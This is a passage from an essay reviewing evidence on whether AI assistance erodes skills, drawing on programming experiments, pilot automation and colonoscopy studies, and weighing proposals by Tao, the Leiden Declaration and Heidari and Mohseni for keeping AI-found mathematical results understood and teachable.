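The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. People could still learn when the assistant wrote their code, if they then made sure they understood it. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

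These programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The best score also comes from just two people. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence that the way people use AI matters, because the students did not choose which program they got.

Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour, and the programmers had little reason to care about Trio afterwards. They were also told to finish as fast as they could, which would have encouraged them to hand the work to the AI assistant. Someone who expected to use the library for years might have asked more questions. But newer AI agents can complete a whole project with much less human involvement than this assistant needed, so people who use them might learn even less.

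Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training. With AI, the consultants could do data-science tasks they could not do before, but they could no longer do these tasks once the AI was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an exoskeleton. A manager could easily have thought that the consultants had acquired a skill, when they had neither gained nor lost one.

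### How unused skills fade

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results on skill decay from 53 articles in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice they had lost an average of 1.4 standard deviations ($d = 1.4$). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then score below about 92% of freshly trained people.

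People lost more of their skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that required accuracy than at tasks that required speed. This is discouraging for research, which is mostly mental work and depends on accuracy. But a skill learned for a course or an experiment is likely to fade faster than one used for 20 years. Researchers who work with AI also get some practice from reading and correcting what it produces, whereas the people studied had stopped using the skill.

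Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they stay in the cockpit while automation does much of the flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They struggled more often and more seriously with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation, and noticing that an instrument had failed.

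Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Perhaps pilots can keep such skills by following what the automation is doing, even without taking over. Or perhaps pilots who are less attentive in general both daydream more and navigate worse.

Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen pilots and had not tested them earlier in their careers. One round of tests cannot show which pilots had lost the ability to navigate without a map display and which had never been good at it, although the study is often treated as evidence that skills decay.

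### Endoscopists before and after AI

Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, by passing a camera through the colon. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Once the software was introduced, they used it on some days and worked without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the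 three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring, but they give no sign that the doctors had started missing the most serious growths.

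The biggest weakness is that the centres' workload, and possibly their mix of patients, changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have inspected each colon more quickly, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the inspections took, an omission that the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou also criticises. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI.

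The results with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found without it in the first period. AI usually raises the detection rate in trials. Unless the software was unhelpful at these centres, a change in the patients or the pace of work probably explains at least part of the drop.

Budzyń and colleagues also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, AI is unlikely to have destroyed their skill in that time. If AI did cause the drop, reduced attention is a more likely explanation. Doctors who expect the software to point out polyps may look less carefully, and may not fully readjust when it is off.

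A Norwegian trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that is quicker to record because it needs no laboratory test.

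Six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. They apparently lost no skill and gained none that lasted.

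Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of attention may therefore fade once doctors no longer expect help. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors would also normally have improved between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average, so a stable score could hide some harm.

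In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) also found no decline in a study of 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre over three years. Doctors there worked both with and without AI, as in Poland, and those who started with high detection rates maintained them in unassisted examinations. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, and the study had no comparable group that worked entirely without AI.

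It is also debatable whether the detection rate measures the right skill. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggested that AI might distract them with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it), and that AI would have made little difference to finding the cancers because they averaged about 2 centimetres across. The team thought unrecorded differences between the patients were a more likely cause.

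Sánchez (2026) reviews AI and doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. That seems right, and the later studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than it did in 2025.

### How far the results apply to research

The experiments on learning probably apply fairly well to doctoral students. A student learning a statistics package or a standard technique is much like the programmers learning Trio. Doctoral students care more about their subject than paid volunteers do, but they also have deadlines and papers to finish. The 17% figure should not be applied to them, because nobody knows how the loss from one hour of work adds up over a five-year doctorate. Students might catch up when they next need the technique, or they might have a machine do it again.

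The colonoscopy studies are a weaker guide to research, because doctors search moving images for small shapes many times a week, while a mathematician may spend a month on one argument. The closest equivalent in research is probably checking for errors. A referee who usually has AI do this might read less carefully without it, though the Norwegian results suggest this could be reversible.

The findings about pilots are more worrying, because the skills the pilots had trouble with are more like a researcher's. A large part of proving a theorem is working out where one is and what to do next. Researchers who use AI for calculations but still choose the approach keep practising that skill, while those who give the whole problem to a team of agents and read the answer are more like a pilot whose mind wanders while the autopilot flies.

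Researchers also need to persist when they are stuck. The Glasgow physicists, for example, matched the Russian sapphire measurements only after many failed attempts. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which people who had worked with AI did significantly worse once it was taken away and were far more likely to give up. If that holds for researchers, the loss of persistence could matter more than forgetting a technique.

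Ntampaka and colleagues, who are mostly astronomers, worry about both kinds of deskilling. A student who has AI write code may finish a project sooner but learn less about software, and a senior scientist who has it summarise papers may get out of practice at judging them. They rely largely on studies of other groups, not all of which are discouraging. Wang and Fan, for example, combined earlier studies and found that ChatGPT improved learning overall. Ntampaka and colleagues conclude that research groups should set different rules depending on what they value. A group that mainly wants to train scientists might use AI as a tutor, while one that wants quick discoveries might accept some loss of training.

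### Testing researchers directly

To measure what newcomers fail to learn, researchers could randomly assign doctoral students to different ways of using AI for a year or two. One group could use it freely, another could use a version that explains and gives hints but does not do the work, and a third could do certain parts of their projects without it. Every six months, all the students would work under supervision without AI. They might explain a recent theorem to a newcomer, find an error planted in a proof, adapt the proof to a slightly different statement, and say which of several approaches to an open problem they would try first.

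Such a study would need far more people than Shen and Tamkin's. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. That is 63 per group if $d$ is 0.5 and 174 if it is 0.3. With 26 per group, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.78 or more, so small studies tend to miss modest harm and to exaggerate the harm they do find. Students in the same research group also influence one another, which would raise the numbers further.

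Studying skill decay needs a different design, because experienced researchers already have the skills. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which everyone works under both conditions in turn. Half of a group of established mathematicians could give up AI for six months while the other half kept using it, then the halves could swap. If their unassisted work got worse during the months with AI and recovered during the months without it, the decline would be reversible with practice. Pure mathematicians would be easier to test this way than chemists, who may need more than six months to finish an experiment.

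Rules against using AI would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, about a third and then a quarter of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the tasks lasted only about an hour. Doctoral students who went without it for a year might also publish less than their competitors, so they would need extra funding or time.

Departments could start more simply by giving third-year doctoral students the same problems every year, to solve without AI, and keeping the results. These would show whether students were still learning the skills, but would not prove that AI had caused a change, because later cohorts might differ for other reasons. Departments would have to begin soon, because the last students who learned to do research before AI could do much of it for them are now finishing their doctorates.

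## Rules proposed for keeping results understood and teachable

In 2026 several mathematicians and philosophers proposed rules for how journals and departments should handle results that nobody can explain. Journals and departments already have to decide what to do with such results, but a two-year study of doctoral students could not produce findings before 2029.

### An expert talk before publication

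Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to earlier work. He would treat a proof as incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even when Lean has checked it. He calls this a rule of thumb and does not say who should judge the talk.

A journal could ask an author to speak for an hour to three specialists and answer their questions. Doing this for the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take about 1,500 person-hours, or nine months' work for one person. Authors would need much longer to prepare, but they would spend that time learning the proof.

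Buckmaster would probably have passed such a test on the first Euler proof, since Tao learned its main ideas from him by phone. OpenAI's October papers would have failed, because they named no authors who could give the talk. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably have failed on the day of its release, when Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around it.

A talk shows that one person understood a proof when they gave it. Freedman explained his proof to leading mathematicians in 1981, but three decades later hardly any younger mathematicians knew it. Recording the talks would help a little, and *Mathematical Discourse*, one of the new projects Tao lists, is already a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks. But Freedman's recorded 2013 lectures led to a usable book only because other people spent years working on them.

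### The Leiden Declaration and the Fields medallists

In June 2026 Alper, Barany and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands the year before. The International Mathematical Union endorses it, and 4,445 people had signed it by late November. It contains 11 recommendations for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and four for policymakers. It also calls on mathematicians who work with companies to follow the same standards.

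Under the declaration, individual mathematicians should disclose the software they used, take responsibility for correctness, and credit earlier work. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose AI use, so disclosure is already common. But a mathematician could do all three, vouching for a proof because Lean had accepted it, and still be unable to explain the argument.

The recommendation most relevant to understanding is that organisations setting policies on machine-found results "might" require people to describe the central arguments. They should also insist on peer-reviewed publication, with blog posts and press releases only as a supplement. A written description is a weaker test of understanding than Tao's talk, because readers can't interrupt to ask questions.

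In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published their own declaration, which is reproduced in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They write that unless mathematicians take up and develop the ideas that AI produces, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost".

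The history of the Polar Inuit kayaks and of Freedman's proof supports the medallists' concern about the chain. But the medallists propose no rules, saying only that the profession will have to adapt "in several ways". M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, complains in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that they wasted a chance to change what mathematical institutions reward.

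### Deciding what to hand over

Heidari and Mohseni offer a test for researchers who are deciding whether to give a task to AI. It has two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** Researchers may hand over the task only if people in their field will still be able to grasp, justify and challenge the results for themselves, and will not lose the skills this takes.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

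A team reviewing a well-organised literature could have AI find and screen the papers, because most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. An anthropologist could not hand the interviews to AI, because the relationship with the people interviewed is the method. AI may fix a mislabelled graph, but if it fixes an error that changes the result, the researchers have to understand what went wrong. In peer review, AI may check statistics and references, while a reviewer whose name the editor knows evaluates the main argument.

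The part of the test about understanding is hard for one person to apply, because it concerns the whole community. A mathematician who gives one lemma to a machine barely affects whether the field keeps a skill, but every other mathematician could reason the same way. The doctors in Acemoglu's model depleted their profession's knowledge through such choices. The test is therefore more useful to a department or a journal than to an individual.

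Heidari and Mohseni also recognise that nobody can see whether a researcher thought about a result before asking an AI. So wherever possible they would check something visible, such as whether a named person can answer for the work without the AI's help.

### Labelling what nobody can explain

Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for results that people have verified but do not yet understand:

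- **Labelling.** A paper that reports an AI-found result states whether anyone can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding.** Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority.** People first explain the results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other results depend on, and those that affect which goals people choose.

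An error in the October release shows why it helps for papers to declare what they depend on. OpenAI withdrew three of its papers the day after the release, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026). In one, the model had used $+1$ where the paper's conventions required $-1$. As a result, a count that should have been zero was not, and a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two papers used the same construction, so they failed too. Only about 42% of the release's main results came with Lean material, so a reader who finds another such error will need to know which papers share the faulty step.

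Labelling results as understood or unexplained would work less well against false explanations. Many doctors believed the acid in lemon juice cured scurvy, so they would have labelled the cure as understood. If naval surgeons had labelled it as unexplained, the Royal Navy might have tested limes before switching to them. Someone therefore has to test the explanation, for example by checking whether another acid also works.

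Heidari and Mohseni allow an exception for urgent cases, in which people would still choose the goals but let AI carry out and interpret the research without trying to follow it. They set four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, researchers disclose the exception, and the results get priority for later explanation.

The democratic condition could be hard to meet in time. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and few parliaments could debate an emergency that quickly. To use the exception, a government would have to decide in advance who could invoke it.

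The four rules and the exception are still proposals, but people have tried similar labels. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an earlier OpenAI release of ten results included a file that listed the main theorems, their locations in the Lean code, and a review status of "agent-reviewed". That label shows who checked the work, but not whether a person can explain it. The preprint server Hexagon comes closer to showing that by asking contributors how much of their paper they understand.

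### A theorem that relies on the Riemann hypothesis

In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard formula for the number of primes below $x$ is wrong by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

whenever $x$ is at least 2,657. There are about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ primes below $10^{30}$, and the formula would miss by less than $2.8 \times 10^{15}$.

Suppose a mathematician publishes a paper in December 2026 that uses this bound to prove a new theorem, with an argument the author found and can explain. Before November, the paper would have had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. A month before the hypothesis was proved, Buckmaster pointed out that a certified proof would make thousands of such theorems unconditional without explaining why the hypothesis is true.

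The labelling rule does not apply to this paper, because no AI found its theorem. The dependence rule does. The paper might state:

> This theorem holds without further assumptions. Its proof uses the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal proof was checked in Lean in November 2026. Mathematicians can explain how the theorem follows from the hypothesis, but cannot yet fully explain why the hypothesis holds.

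The last sentence could be dropped only once mathematicians can explain, defend and criticize the proof. Heidari and Mohseni set no threshold, so number theorists would have to choose one. A reasonable minimum would be a complete written proof that referees had accepted, which could close the thirteen gaps in Rubinstein's guide or take another route. Several people who had not worked on the original should also be able to give Tao's expert talk, find an error planted in the argument, and adapt the argument to a related function without AI.

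The label might also need to be restored if those specialists retired without teaching anyone. Topologists would have had reason to put a warning on Freedman's theorem by 2010. A field could review the labels on its most used results every ten years.

Some authors could drop the label immediately by relying on a weaker hypothesis. If a theorem only needs the error to be at most about $x^c$ for some $c$ below 1, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is enough, and experts worked through the proof of that hypothesis within two weeks. The author in this example cannot do this, because Schoenfeld's bound requires the full Riemann hypothesis.

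Number theorists are used to writing "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", so the first papers would need little extra work. But every paper that cites this theorem would have to repeat the warning, and so would every paper that cites those papers. After a few years much of number theory might carry the warning, and readers might stop noticing it. A database that tracked these dependencies automatically would be more useful than a sentence in each paper.

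### Early training without AI

Heidari and Mohseni want new researchers to work without AI on the parts of research that build skill, until they can do and judge those parts independently. These parts include reading the main literature, choosing and carrying out methods, finding their own errors, and working out what the results mean. Supervisors would decide when a student was competent, and the student could then use AI more freely. Tao would also restrict AI quite tightly when training mathematicians, because the purpose of that training is not to produce correct homework.

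The Turkish school trial supports limiting programs that give away answers, but its results with the guarded tutor give no reason to ban AI from training altogether. Heidari and Mohseni accept AI tutoring that leads to real understanding. Ntampaka and colleagues describe a "craftsmanship" laboratory that would use AI mainly as a tutor and accept slower research as a result.

Students could also reproduce known results by hand. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do most of the replication that science needs, but they value doing it by hand as training. A student might read a recent theorem, put the paper away and reconstruct the proof, or repeat an experiment whose result the supervisor already knows. Doing this one day a week would take up a fifth of a doctorate.

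Universities cannot reliably enforce bans on AI help by scanning students' writing. Ntampaka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Heidari and Mohseni propose examining students in person instead, by having them defend their methods aloud, carry out an analysis live, and criticise work they have not seen before.

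Oral examinations are centuries old, so departments know how to run them. But in the usual doctoral defence, students discuss their own thesis and can rehearse their answers. Asking them to criticise an unfamiliar paper better tests whether they could notice a machine's mistake. Heidari and Mohseni cite studies of how AI affects learning, but no trial showing that these examinations preserve research skills.

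### Money for explanation

Unpaid referees and volunteers do much of the checking and explaining of new results. At the July 2026 congress of mathematicians, recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, Ravi Vakil said that people would not be eager to check large numbers of AI proofs. He did not intend to check the ones in his own inbox either, because doing so is "not fun".

In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI results. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI promised $5 million plus models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude. The foundation will manage grants for workshops, conferences and similar activities.

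It is sensible to pay for meetings, because Freedman's proof, the classification of finite simple groups and the sapphire measurements all needed people to spend weeks or months together. But $15 million is small compared with the backlog. Explaining all 722 October papers might take about 360 working years, which would cost $54 million at $150,000 a year. The $15 million would pay for 100 working years if all of it were cash. It could still achieve a lot if mathematicians chose the best papers and ignored most of the others.

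Other programmes mainly help people produce results. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, whose founding donor is XTX Markets, supports projects that apply AI to mathematics and lists 29 first grants. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, who could use them to understand existing proofs or to generate more.

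### Credit, journals and arXiv

Calegari (2026) argues in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that mathematicians have more control over jobs than over companies. He wants departments to hire people who rework machine proofs and find new questions in them, much as Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon did with the classification of finite simple groups. Interest in finite groups declined after the classification was announced, even though good questions remained, which shows the danger of declaring a subject finished.

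Heidari and Mohseni propose judging researchers on a few works that the researchers choose themselves, and giving more credit for textbooks and review articles. They would judge supervisors by what their students go on to do, since AI can easily inflate the number of papers a supervisor and student write together.

These changes would answer a fair complaint about the medallists' declaration. Pachter (2026) argues in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that mathematicians themselves have not put understanding first or taken good care of students and ideas. Doğan similarly points out that departments count papers and judge postdocs by their publication lists, so it is odd to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing what institutions reward.

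Journals seem to be moving in a different direction from Tao's rule. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes an emerging consensus on several editorial boards that they should judge a paper by the quality of its mathematics, however much AI contributed. Baker agrees, but warns that hiring and prize committees have long treated publications as evidence of ability. If a published paper no longer shows what its author can do, committees will need other evidence. Even if no journal adopted Tao's rule, hiring committees could apply it at the job talk, which many departments already hold.

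Heidari and Mohseni also recommend limiting how many papers each author may submit, to protect human reviewers. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two papers a month per author, which it called a stopgap. The limit may slow the most prolific submitters, but it does not show whether they understand what they submit.

### Objections and replies

Tao's rule would keep some true and useful results out of journals. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said on the same Quanta Magazine panel as Vakil that a week later people used the proof's ideas to settle an unrelated problem about sums and products. They could not have done so if OpenAI had withheld the proof until it satisfied a panel of experts.

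Tao's rule need not stop anyone from posting a proof online. A journal could wait to publish a result until someone could explain it, and other mathematicians could meanwhile use the posted version with Heidari and Mohseni's label on it. This would answer most of the objection from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who argues in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians have always used theorems they did not fully understand, and that formally verified machine proofs give them more tools. Nguyen also compares the change to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without any expertise. But engineers understand satellite navigation and can repair it, so the comparison does not cover a proof that nobody can explain.

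Companies do not have to follow any of these rules. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its program AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but it did not publish the program's methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, as Scientific American reports. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their recommendations are not enough to preserve understanding if only the scientific community follows them.

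Criticism from mathematicians may have some influence. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced an independent *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* to guide how it reviews and communicates AI results. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) connects the company's later donation to the criticism. But OpenAI released the 722 papers only 15 days after announcing the group, still without proper attribution. Mathematicians have more leverage over their own colleagues, who need jobs and journal publications, than over a company that can publish on its own website.

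Authors might also recite an explanation they do not understand, perhaps after an AI has coached them on likely questions. An examiner can make this harder by changing a hypothesis and asking which step fails, or by asking for a smaller example. Someone who can answer many such questions has probably learned the proof, even if the coaching began as a way to pass. They may still forget it or never use it. In Yu and Thompson's car-park experiment, everyone passed a test on a procedure, but many pairs did not use one afterwards. A second talk given a year later by a student of the author would be better evidence that the field could keep the result.

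AI may soon explain proofs better than their authors do. Doğan asks why machines that become extremely good at proving theorems should remain poor at other parts of mathematics, and Tao expects AI writing to improve considerably. If so, it would make little sense to reject a paper because its author explained the proof badly when an AI could explain it well to anyone who asked. A journal could instead require that some person, author or not, can explain the result. Under that rule, Rubinstein could speak for Alpöge's proof once he understood it.

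Either version of the rule allows people to learn the explanation from a machine. Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. Heidari then presented the paper to colleagues and revised it in response to their questions.
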